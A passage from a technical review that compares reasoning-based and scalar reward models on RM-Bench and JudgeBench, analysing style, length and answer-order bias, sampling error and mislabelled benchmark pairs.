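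The safety pairs are less subtle. For 157 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, the wrong answer is a refusal. The other 284 prompts are harmful, so the correct answer is a refusal, and the wrong one, written by an uncensored Llama model, contains the dangerous material. Most of the reward models in the paper's top 20 get more than 85% of the safety comparisons right.

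GPT-4o's answers are long and use Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer twice, first removing the Markdown and then summarising the plain text, so each prompt has three correct and three wrong answers. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, 351 in the detailed plain-text style and 423 with Markdown. Correct code answers average 503, 628 and 664 tokens, so the Markdown version is about ten times as long as the concise one in chat but only 1.3 times as long in code.

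Pairing every correct answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons. The easy score is accuracy on the three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. The normal score is accuracy on the three where the styles match, and the hard score is accuracy on the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The overall score averages all nine, with the four domains weighted equally.

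In one of the paper's examples, two concise answers about what Schrödinger's cat illustrates are identical except that the wrong one has "entanglement" where the correct one has "quantum superposition". URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a scalar reward model, scores the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, a difference of 0.01. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

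To fill in the matrix, suppose the clause would also add 0.19 to the correct answer, and Markdown would add another 0.10 to either answer. The model would then choose as follows.

| | Wrong, concise (4.47) | Wrong, detailed (4.66) | Wrong, Markdown (4.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise (4.48) | Correct answer (normal) | Wrong answer (hard) | Wrong answer (hard) |
| Correct, detailed (4.67) | Correct answer (easy) | Correct answer (normal) | Wrong answer (hard) |
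| Correct, Markdown (4.77) | Correct answer (easy) | Correct answer (easy) | Correct answer (normal) |

On this prompt the model scores 100% on easy comparisons, 100% on normal ones, where the answers' styles match, and 0% on hard ones, where the wrong answer looks better. Its overall score is 67%.

More generally, let *m* be the score advantage that correct content earns and *b* the advantage that a more elaborate style earns. The model picks the correct answer when

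$$\text{easy: } m + b > 0 \qquad \text{normal: } m > 0 \qquad \text{hard: } m - b > 0$$

A larger *m*, meaning the model better separates right answers from wrong ones, tends to raise all three scores. A smaller *b*, meaning a weaker style preference, raises the hard score, tends to lower the easy score and does not change the normal score. If *b* is negative, the model scores plain answers higher, and its hard score can exceed its easy score.

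The easy-hard gap (the easy score minus the hard score) is therefore an imperfect measure of bias. It shrinks when *b* shrinks, but also when *m* becomes too large for any plausible style bonus to change the verdict. The normal score is also imperfect in chat. The detailed wrong answers there are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones, so a judge that favours length loses some points even when the styles match.

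### How many pairs a judge sees

A scalar model scores each of the six answers to a prompt separately, and a program derives the nine comparisons from those scores. A pairwise judge has to make each comparison separately, which comes to 11,943 judgements across RM-Bench, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, timed the 32B RM-R1 at 10.3 seconds per judgement on two H100 chips, compared with 0.25 seconds for a 70B scalar model. At that speed, RM-R1 would take about 34 hours to make all 11,943 judgements one at a time.

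Papers on pairwise judges describe the test differently. Whitehouse and colleagues report about 4,000 samples, which is close to three pairs per prompt (3,981 in total) rather than nine, and show each pair in a single random order. Chen, Li and colleagues also describe three items of varying difficulty per sample, though they report easy, normal and hard scores. If J1 judged only pairs with matching styles, its overall score would correspond to other models' normal scores. The 4,000 figure may only reflect a different way of counting, but with this uncertainty, differences of a few points between J1 and RM-R1 on this benchmark mean little.

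### The easy-hard gap in the RM-R1 paper

Chen, Li and colleagues report scores at each level of difficulty for about 40 models. The table lists ten of these models, with the gap calculated from each model's easy and hard scores.

| Model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
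| GPT-4o | General model as judge | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 24.7 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model as judge | 83.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 18.4 | 75.2 |
| JudgeLRM | Reasoning, with RL | 73.2 | 66.2 | 54.8 | 18.4 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-7B | Reasoning, with RL | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 19.5 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | Reasoning, with RL | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 7.8 | 72.4 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Reasoning, with RL | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 15.9 | 79.1 |
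| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-32B | Reasoning, with RL | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 | 83.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | General chat model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | 64.8 |

The paper prints JudgeLRM's normal score as 766.2, an obvious misprint, and 66.2 is the value that fits its overall score.

INF-ORM has the highest overall score of the scalar models. It picks the correct answer in 76.1% of normal pairs, where the answers have matching styles, but in only 44.8% of hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. Random guessing would score 50%. The best RM-R1 model scores 2.3 points lower than INF-ORM on easy pairs, where the correct answer is more elaborate, but 9.3 points higher on normal pairs and 31.9 points higher on hard pairs. Its higher normal score shows that it is better at telling right from wrong, which may also explain part of its much larger lead on hard pairs.

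A small gap is unimpressive when the easy score is low, because random guessing would produce no gap. JudgeLRM's gap is as small as Gemini's, but JudgeLRM misjudges more than a quarter of the pairs in which style favours the correct answer. The 7B RM-R1 trained from a DeepSeek-distilled model has the smallest gap in its family, 7.8 points, partly because its easy score is 3.3 points lower than the other 7B version's.

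SOLAR's results show that the hard score can be misleading on its own. SOLAR scores 69.4 on hard pairs, above the 14B RM-R1-Qwen's 68.8 and one point below the 32B version. But its accuracy drops to 57.5% when the correct answer is the more elaborate one, so it leans towards plainer answers. This preference raises accuracy on hard pairs, just as the more common preference for elaborate answers raises it on easy pairs. SOLAR also has the best chat score in the table, 78.6%.

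Training data alone can produce either preference. The RM-R1 table includes several 13B Tülu models trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs so that the probabilities it assigns to answers can serve as scores. The version trained on the HH-RLHF dataset scores 53.6 on easy, 63.0 on normal and 69.6 on hard, while the version trained on the Nectar dataset scores 86.7, 64.3 and 25.4. These two models, neither of which writes any reasoning before scoring an answer, are about equally good at telling right from wrong when the styles match, but their hard scores differ by 44 points.

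Liu, Yao and colleagues used four scalar models from the same Tülu series to test whether RM-Bench scores predict how language models trained with a reward model perform. When an evaluation corrected for length and formatting, scores fell less for language models trained with reward models that had higher hard scores in chat. Across mathematics, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench scores and the trained models' results was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This evidence is weak because it comes from four reward models and uses the hard score for mathematics and safety but the normal score for code.

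### J1's overall scores

In their main results, Whitehouse and colleagues report only overall RM-Bench scores, but they compare J1 with three others built on the same Llama base models.

| Size | Llama, no further training | Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 54.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| 70B | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 |

J1 scores 19.4 points above its base model at 8B and 13.2 points above it at 70B. The distilled models, which learned to reason from 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 outputs and had no special training as judges, score 15.3 and 11.3 points above the same bases. General training in reasoning is therefore enough to produce most of the improvement on this benchmark.

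J1 beats EvalPlanner, which was trained on the same pairs with two rounds of DPO, by 5.3 points at 8B and 0.6 at 70B. The 0.6-point lead is smaller than the effect of small changes to the 8B recipe. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts lowered J1's 8B score from 73.4% to 70.8%, and either adding a format reward or using a different prompt lowered it to 71.8%. These results therefore show no clear benefit from online reinforcement learning over DPO at 70B.

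DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model not trained specifically to judge, scored 88.6% in the same comparison, higher than any published score for RM-R1 or J1.

### Better answers or weaker style preference

As with the Reward Reasoning Model, the gains of RM-R1 are largest on problems with checkable answers, here mathematics and code.

| Domain | INF-ORM-70B | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-32B | Difference |
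|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.6 | 91.8 | 26.2 |
| Code | 56.8 | 74.1 | 17.3 |
| Chat | 66.3 | 74.2 | 7.9 |
| Safety | 94.8 | 95.4 | 0.6 |

Because the domains have equal weight, mathematics and code account for 84% of the difference in overall score.

This fits a pattern that Liu, Yao and colleagues found in scalar models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has a hard score of 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, and an implied average of about 64% in chat and safety. The low score in code is better explained by the model giving working and broken programs nearly the same score. A stronger pull from length cannot explain it, because the styles differ least in length in code. With *m* close to zero, even a small style bonus decides which response scores higher. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, has the same weakness. Its correctness scores clearly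 separated right from wrong answers in safety but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

Solving a problem raises *m* so much that scores in mathematics and code are weak evidence about *b*. Chat is better for detecting a change in style preference, because the judge often has nothing to calculate. On chat, the best RM-R1 model scores 74.2%, against 73.4% for Self-taught-evaluator-70B, a reasoning judge trained without reinforcement learning, and 71.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These scores are too close to rank, because with only 129 chat prompts, each has a standard error between 1.3 and 3.9 points, depending on how correlated the nine comparisons for each prompt are. The hard score within chat would be more informative, but the RM-R1 table does not break difficulty down by domain.

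An example in *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training can also weaken the preference. A user asks how long it takes to become a certified public accountant. A short answer gives four to five years of education. A long answer with Markdown gives two to three years, then mentions a requirement equivalent to about five years of study. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model from which ReasonGRM starts, identified the contradiction but gave more weight to the long answer's detail and chose it. After training, the model identified the same contradiction and chose the short answer. However, this is a single case that the developers selected to illustrate their method.

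### What reasoning adds to the same data

In the RM-R1 paper's most direct test of reasoning, Chen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to output only a verdict. They compared it with versions that reason first, keeping the base model and data the same.

| Training | Reasons before the verdict | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 examples | No | 74.8 |
| Verdicts only, all the data | No | 75.4 |
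| Written judgements, then verdicts only | No | 76.7 |
| Written judgements only, about 9,000 examples | Yes | 76.3 |
| Written judgements, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 79.1 |

The full recipe beats verdict-only training on the same data by 3.7 points, a modest gain compared with RM-R1's lead over the scalar models. This RM-R1 leads INF-ORM by 8.2 points, but the verdict-only model already leads it by 4.5. Some of the lead over INF-ORM probably comes from the base model and the training data, and some from seeing both answers together, which makes a one-word difference easier to spot.

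Reasoning helped more on RMB, which was not designed to vary style. In the same comparison, verdict-only training scored 65.9% there and RM-R1 scored 73.0%. So the benefit of reasoning is not specific to style. The ablation doesn't include separate scores for easy and hard pairs, so we can't tell how much of the 3.7-point gain on RM-Bench came from the hard pairs.

The starting model affected scores more than the reasoning did. The 32B RM-R1 built on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 4.8 points higher than the one built on the ordinary Qwen model, even though the DeepSeek-based model skipped the stage of imitating written judgements.

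The 8,504 pairs in RM-R1's training data that target length bias come from the OffsetBias dataset and make up about 12% of the total. None of the paper's main ablations removes them, so their share of the improvement is unknown. They cannot be the whole explanation, because Skywork's own scalar models were trained on the public collection of 80,000 pairs that includes them and still have wide gaps of 42.4 points for the 8B Llama model and 23.1 for a 27B Gemma model. The comparison is imperfect, however, because RM-R1's training data excludes the Skywork pairs with the giveaway marker.

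### Which scores other groups have measured

Later papers by Jiao and colleagues, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, and by Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, all list RM-R1-Qwen-32B at 79.1%, the score its developers reported. Jiao and colleagues explain that they preferred published results where these existed, and their 82.7% for J1-70B also matches the original. New runs of a judge that samples its reasoning would rarely match every figure to the decimal, so the RM-Bench scores for RM-R1 and J1 in these three papers still rest on the developers' own measurements.

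Chen, Li and colleagues, who have a competing model, probably measured JudgeLRM's 64.7% themselves. They ran baseline models when the weights and prompts were public and otherwise used published figures. The later papers repeat this score.

The DeepSeek-GRM paper contains no RM-Bench result, and the RM-R1 paper leaves the model's entry blank because its weights were not public at the time. Jiao and colleagues later list 72.7% for the 27B model. Liu, Yan and colleagues report the same overall figure, with 84.6% on easy, 76.5% on normal and 57.0% on hard. Someone other than the original authors probably ran the model, but the two overall figures are identical, so they count as one measurement.

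If the breakdown is accurate, it is the least favourable evidence for the idea that reasoning corrects style bias. DeepSeek-GRM scores slightly below GPT-4o on the hard pairs, and the gap between its easy and hard scores is 27.6 points. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model with the same base, scores 78.0 on easy pairs, 69.2 on normal pairs and 54.9 on hard pairs, a gap of 23.1 points. DeepSeek-GRM is 7.3 points better than the scalar model when the styles match but only 2.1 points better on the hard pairs. Reinforcement learning made the judge better at recognising correct answers but no less sensitive to style.

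Jiao and colleagues also report 84.0% for the 32B Reward Reasoning Model and list it among the models they evaluated themselves. The best RM-R1, which has the same R1-distilled Qwen base, scores 83.9%. Two groups using different data and prompts reached almost the same result from the same base model, which again suggests that the base model matters more than the details of the recipe. The 84.0% may not come from an independent run, though, because the same list includes Self-taught-evaluator-70B, whose scores match those in the RM-R1 paper on all three benchmarks.

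### Rivals with and without reinforcement learning

Newer judges score higher than the early ones on this benchmark. ReasonGRM, a 32B model trained in alternating stages of reinforcement learning and imitation of its own best reasoning, scores 86.3%. BR-RM, the model in *Think Twice*, first picks up to three criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads both answers in light of those problems. Reinforcement learning trains both steps on whether the final verdict is right. BR-RM scores 85.0% at 8B and 85.9% at 14B.

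CDRRM reaches similar scores without reinforcement learning. A large Qwen3 model prepares the training data by comparing the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, quoting the passages that make the difference, and condensing them into a short list of rules. Liu, Yan and colleagues keep a list only if a judge that follows it reaches the right verdict. An 8B Qwen3 model then learns from 3,000 such examples to write rules for new pairs, and a second copy of Qwen3-8B, with no extra training, applies them.

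Qwen3-8B scores 74.7% on RM-Bench when it judges directly. Rules from a generator trained without the detailed comparison raise that only to 75.0%, while rules from the full method raise it to 86.1%. A judge can therefore become robust on the hard pairs without itself being trained by reinforcement learning. The system still writes out rules and applies them before it gives a verdict, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary.

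BR-RM-8B and CDRRM-8B share a base model, which makes their scores easier to compare.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR-RM-8B (reinforcement learning) | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 15.6 |
| CDRRM-8B, untrained judge (written rules) | 90.4 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 9.3 |

CDRRM gains 5.0 points on the hard pairs, loses 1.3 on the easy ones and barely changes on the normal ones. This pattern is consistent with a weaker style preference and no improvement in telling right responses from wrong ones.

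Work aimed directly at reducing bias often has this effect. In the RM-Bench paper, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a scalar model trained with the OffsetBias data, scores 50.2 on the hard pairs, against 43.3 for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, also a scalar model built on Llama 3. Its easy score is lower, at 84.6 against 86.5, and its normal score is about the same. Losing a few easy points is reasonable if they came from style. But a method that goes too far ends up like SOLAR, and it would look better for doing so if judged by the hard score alone.

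One of CDRRM's examples comes close to this. The prompt asks for an executive summary of a marketing company's website. The correct answer is one complete paragraph, and the wrong answer is a long formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Judging directly, Qwen3-8B praised the report as comprehensive and missed the break. CDRRM generated two rules, one against answers that are cut off and one against unrequested headings and bullet points. The first rule identifies a real fault, but the second would count against any Markdown answer to this prompt, right or wrong, so on the hard pairs it helps the judge without any check of the content. The example also shows a weakness in the benchmark, because a judge can find the better answer without any information about the company. If many of the wrong chat answers break off like this one, part of the chat score measures whether a judge detects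 an unfinished sentence.

It is still unclear from this evidence whether a scalar model could do as well. The scalar models in these comparisons are mostly from 2024 and have older bases than the Qwen3 judges, so their wide gaps may be due to their age as well as their lack of reasoning. The main results tables in *Think Twice*, *ReasonGRM* and *CDRRM* leave out Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 series of scalar models built on a much larger effort to collect preference data. A fair test would be to train a scalar model and a reasoning judge from the same recent base on the same pairs, then report easy, normal and hard scores for both.

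## Results on JudgeBench, where correctness separates the answers

Most of RM-R1's lead on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code, where a judge can work out the answer itself. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a test made up entirely of questions with checkable answers. They argue that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only when both answers pass both checks.

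### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

GPT-4o answers each question several times, and a program compares every attempt with the known solution. Tan and colleagues drop the questions that GPT-4o always gets right or always gets wrong. For the rest, they pair a right answer with a wrong one. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge with college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Another 98 test reasoning and 56 test mathematics, using puzzles and competition problems from LiveBench. The last 42 use programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

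Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, as in most of RM-Bench, so a judge can't pick the winner by recognising a stronger model's style. The wrong answers in JudgeBench are real failed attempts, whereas the wrong chat answers in RM-Bench contain errors that a model was asked to add. The automatic checkers sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting, so GPT-4o-mini checked the answers again, and the researchers removed those on which the two checks disagreed.

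JudgeBench therefore tests whether a judge can find the error. It doesn't vary length or formatting, so it can't show directly whether a judge prefers long or well-formatted answers. Bias matters when the judge can't find the error and has to choose on some other basis.

The pairs are hardest for the model that wrote the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on the pairs built from GPT-4o's answers, but only 44.8% on 270 pairs built from its own. GPT-4o's score changed much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's. The results below use the GPT-4o pairs.

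### What guessing would score

Tan and colleagues show each pair in both orders. A judge scores if it picks the right answer twice, or if it picks the right answer once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, and one that chose at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie would score 33%. A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict in both orders, so it would score about 50% if length had nothing to do with correctness.

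Scalar reward models also have a 50% baseline, because they score each answer separately. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing, but that is true only if its guesses don't depend on the order of the answers.

### J1's scores

Whitehouse and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy for J1, a slightly stricter rule because a tie never counts as correct.

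| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 42.0 | 60.0 |

On the same test, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 64.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9%.

J1 scores 9.7 points higher than its base model at 8B and 11.4 points higher at 70B. The 8B base model was only 7.3 points above random guessing, so J1-8B more than doubles that margin.

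The distilled models, which gained more than ten points over their bases on RM-Bench, score slightly below them on JudgeBench. The scoring may be one reason, since a model whose verdict changes when the two answers are swapped loses points on JudgeBench but not on RM-Bench. On the correctness part of PPE, where each pair appears in only one order, the distilled 70B model beats its base by 5.4 points.

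The prompt and scoring rule matter almost as much as J1's training. Tan and colleagues tested the same 8B base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a prompt that asks the judge to write its own answer first and allows ties. It scored 40.9%, 8.6 points more than in Whitehouse and colleagues' test and 1.1 points below J1-8B. The tie rule makes the comparison inexact, but a better prompt may provide some of what J1-8B gained from training.

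### How much 350 pairs can show

A score on 350 pairs is an estimate of how the judge would do on many more pairs of the same kind. For a judge that scores 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{350}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 65%. The error is larger within a category. At the same score it is 3.9 points for the 154 knowledge pairs and 7.6 points for the 42 coding pairs.

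If two judges each score about 60% and their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3.7 points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be noise. J1's gains over its base models are 2.7 standard errors at 8B and 3.1 at 70B, so neither is likely to be chance. DeepSeek-R1's lead of 8.9 points over J1-70B is 2.5 standard errors, so it is also fairly unlikely to be chance, but o1-mini's lead of 4.2 points over J1-70B could be.

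Comparing two judges pair by pair can be more precise. Some questions are hard for every judge, and those on which both judges are right or both are wrong tell us nothing about which is better. Let *b* be the number of pairs that only the first judge gets right, *c* the number that only the second gets right, and *n* the total. The difference in score is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

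J1-70B got 210 pairs right and EvalPlanner-70B got 198, a lead of 12 pairs, or 3.4 percentage points. Testing whether the lead is real requires the verdicts on individual pairs, because the published totals don't show how many pairs only one model got right. If J1 alone was right on 21 pairs and EvalPlanner alone on 9, the standard error is 1.6 points and the lead is probably real. If those counts were 56 and 44, the standard error is 2.9 points and the lead could be due to chance.

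None of this covers variation between training runs. Small changes to the reward and the prompt moved J1-8B's score between 40.3% and 44.9%.

### Scores for the other reasoning judges

Of the four early judges, only J1 has a JudgeBench score that can be traced to a measurement. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves RM-R1's JudgeBench entry blank, and includes JudgeLRM and the 32B Reward Reasoning Model in its RM-Bench table but not in its JudgeBench results. It lists DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 69.0% on JudgeBench without a source. Liang and colleagues leave DeepSeek-GRM's entry blank, and Chen, Gao and colleagues give 69.0% as its score on RMB, a different benchmark. The JudgeBench figure may be a copying error and is too doubtful to use.

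Wu and colleagues' own judge, F/S-RM, can either name the better answer at once or reason first. With reasoning, the 8B version gets 72.4% of its verdicts right, compared with 70.8% for J1-70B. Both figures are shares of 700 verdicts, one for each order of the 350 pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The paper's table shows a wider gap because it lists J1-70B at 60.0%, a score that counts a pair only if both verdicts are correct. A more detailed table in the same paper uses a third method. It lists GPT-4o at 59.8%, the unweighted average of its four category scores, although its score over all 350 pairs is 56.6%.

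Other papers use different rules. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), for example, shows the judge each pair once, in a random order, to avoid a second run. This is a reasonable way to estimate accuracy, but the results can't be compared directly with position-consistent scores.

Liang and colleagues use the strict rule, so their scores are easier to compare with J1's. Qwen3-8B, with no training as a judge, scores 54.3%, far above the 42.0% they report for J1-8B, a figure they appear to have copied from its developers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on labelled pairs raises Qwen3-8B to 55.4% and Qwen3-4B from 50.0% to 51.1%. Each gain is four pairs out of 350. J1-8B gained 34 pairs from the same kind of training, possibly because its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, had more to learn. Qwen3 had already learned to reason before Liang and colleagues trained it. ConsistRM, their method without human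 labels, reaches 56.1% at 4B and 56.9% at 8B, but only the 4B gain is large enough to be very interesting.

### Scalar models on the same pairs

Scalar reward models do better on JudgeBench than you might expect from the wide gaps between their easy and hard scores on RM-Bench. In Tan and colleagues' tests, five of them scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same base model as J1-8B, scored 62.3%.

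That is 20 points above J1-8B's headline score, but the scalar model also has a higher chance baseline, at 50%. J1-8B was right 57.3% of the time when averaged over the two orders, so a fairer comparison gives a gap of 5 points, which could be due to chance. At 70B, J1's average of 70.8% is almost the same as the 70.2% that Wu and colleagues list for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model with a closely related base. Running J1 once per pair therefore gives no clear improvement in accuracy over a scalar model of the same size, though the two kinds of model were trained on different data.

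Newer models give a similar result. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar model from the 2025 series that the main RM-Bench comparisons left out, scores 73.4%. F/S-RM-8B starts from the same Qwen3 base and scores 72.4% with reasoning. Wu and colleagues trained F/S-RM on 20,000 examples and put the scalar model's training set at 20 million, so reasoning may make up for having less data. On RM-Bench, where style varies, F/S-RM scores 88.2% and the scalar model 82.6%.

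The older scalar models were weakest on programming. Four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on the coding pairs, the same as guessing.

### Where judges stand in 2026

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, had the highest score in these papers. With its reasoning effort set to high, it scored 80.9% under Tan and colleagues' rule and judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. At the low setting it scored 70.6%, so more reasoning raised the same model's score by about ten points.

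Recent work gives few figures for the strongest current models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports 74.6% for a Claude Haiku model before the researchers altered any answers, but that figure may combine JudgeBench with another test, LLMBar. The best current models probably score higher than o3-mini did, because models have improved so much since its release. The highest score they could reach depends partly on how accurate JudgeBench's labels are.

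### Wrong labels and a harder version

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by comparing the verdicts of 114 models. Stronger models agree with the label on a correctly labelled pair more often than weaker ones do, so a label is suspect when they agree with it less often. They found this pattern in 21 (9%) of the 241 JudgeBench pairs they could analyse, including 14 of the 97 knowledge pairs.

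A suspect label isn't always wrong, because strong models can make the same mistake. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, 81% of the suspect items turned out to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made most of those decisions after reading other models' arguments, so the check isn't independent of strong models' judgments. Land and Bikel also read the clearest cases themselves.

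One JudgeBench pair comes from a question about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path. The correct distance is 209.1 metres, but when MMLU-Pro expanded the question to ten options, the answer key ended up pointing to 198.7 metres. JudgeBench inherited that key, so the pair compares 198.7 with 202.7, and both are wrong. In another pair, both answers correctly say that a cut produces four pieces, and they were paired only because GPT-4o-mini extracted the word "bold" from one of them instead of the number 4. In a coding pair, a slow program is labelled better than a faster one because the faster one needed a library that the test system lacked.

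If the same share of labels were suspect across all 350 pairs, about 30 would be unreliable. That matters little for a judge that scores 42% or 60%, but o3-mini missed only 67 pairs, and bad labels could account for many of those misses.

The audit also raises a doubt about Skywork-Reward-V2. The series' Llama 8B model agreed with 78% of the suspect labels across several preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have been trained on the test data or tuned too closely to such benchmarks, though they can't confirm either. They didn't report this for the Qwen3-8B version, but that model's 73.4% still deserves some caution.

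*BiasScope* (2026) introduces a harder successor, JudgeBench-Pro. The researchers took 620 JudgeBench pairs, the same number as the 350 GPT-4o pairs and 270 Claude pairs combined, and generated ten versions of each with a bias added. They filtered the 6,200 results and checked by hand that bias had caused the misjudgements. Most of the five strong models they tested scored close to 50% or lower. Scores are lower than on JudgeBench partly because the new set favours cases that had already misled a judge. JudgeBench-Pro tests resistance to bias much more directly than the original, but its scores don't estimate how often such biases mislead a judge in ordinary use.

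### Better problem-solving or less bias

Judges tend to do well on JudgeBench when they can answer the questions themselves. Tan and colleagues asked four models to solve the problems and then to judge the pairs. For three of them, the two scores differed by at most two points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 64.6% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The scores were much further apart in coding, where Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Finding a subtle fault in someone else's program seems to be a different skill from writing a correct one.

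F/S-RM gives the cleanest view of what reasoning adds, because the same model judges with and without it.

| Category | 4B, no reasoning | 4B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.6 | 58.0 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Reasoning | 66.8 | 77.0 | 58.6 | 77.6 |
| Mathematics | 75.4 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 82.1 |
| Coding | 65.5 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 81.0 |

At 8B, reasoning before judging adds 19.0 points on the reasoning pairs and 13.1 on the coding pairs, but nothing on the knowledge pairs. This is what we'd expect if the benefit comes from working out answers, since thinking for longer can't supply a fact the model never learned. If reasoning mainly reduced bias, scores on the knowledge pairs should have improved too, because a judge is most open to bias when it doesn't know the answer.

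The 8B model's individual verdicts with and without reasoning were surprisingly unrelated. Of 700 verdicts, 452 were right without reasoning, 505 were right with it, and 325 were right both times. If the two sets were completely unrelated, we'd expect 326 to be right both times. A bias that affected both modes in the same way should have produced more shared errors than we'd expect by chance, though opposite preferences for the first or second answer may have hidden such a bias. Reasoning corrected 180 verdicts but made 127 correct ones wrong. Because the two sets are so unrelated, comparing them pair by pair is no more precise than comparing the totals.

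Chen, Hu and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind for JudgeLRM. On the PandaLM test, it improved more over its base model in categories where more of the questions needed reasoning. They call this strong evidence, but the correlation is only 0.20. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further by training a judge, TIR-Judge, to run code while it reasons. Its largest lead over other reasoning judges was 7.7%, in pairwise tests over seven benchmarks.

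The share of pairs that J1-8B judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0%, but its average accuracy over the two orders rose only from 54.9% to 57.3%, a change within sampling error. The share it got right in neither order also rose, from 22.6% to 27.5%. J1-8B did become less sensitive to order, but most of its gain on JudgeBench came from giving the same verdict in both orders more often, whether right or wrong, rather than from better judgement.

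Whitehouse and colleagues don't report separate orders for the 70B base model on JudgeBench, so the same calculation isn't possible there. On the correctness part of PPE, which has about 12,700 pairs and much less sampling error than JudgeBench, single-order accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% at 70B and from 54.7% to 59.2% at 8B. J1-70B therefore got better at recognising correct answers, and its 11.4-point gain on JudgeBench probably reflects both better problem-solving and steadier verdicts. At 70B, the PPE improvement was largest in mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%, and J1 had trained on problems from the same source.

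## Whether verdicts survive swapping the two answers

On JudgeBench, J1-8B improved mostly by giving the same verdict in both orders more often. Swapping the answers is an unusually clean test of bias because it changes only their order, which gives the judge no good reason to change its verdict. Users most need a judge when the two answers are close in quality. Order also matters most for these pairs, according to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

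### Three remedies

Whitehouse and colleagues tried three remedies in J1. The simplest puts each pair in the training batch twice, once in each order, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets a reward of 1 on one copy and 0 on the other. When the judge can't decide which answer is better, favouring a slot brings neither advantage nor penalty, because the reward averages 0.5 whichever slot it prefers.

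The consistency reward does penalise this habit, because the judge earns 1 only if it picks the right answer in both orders. Suppose it can't decide a pair and picks the first answer with probability *q*. To be right both times it must pick the first answer in one order and the second in the other, so its average reward is

$$q(1-q)$$

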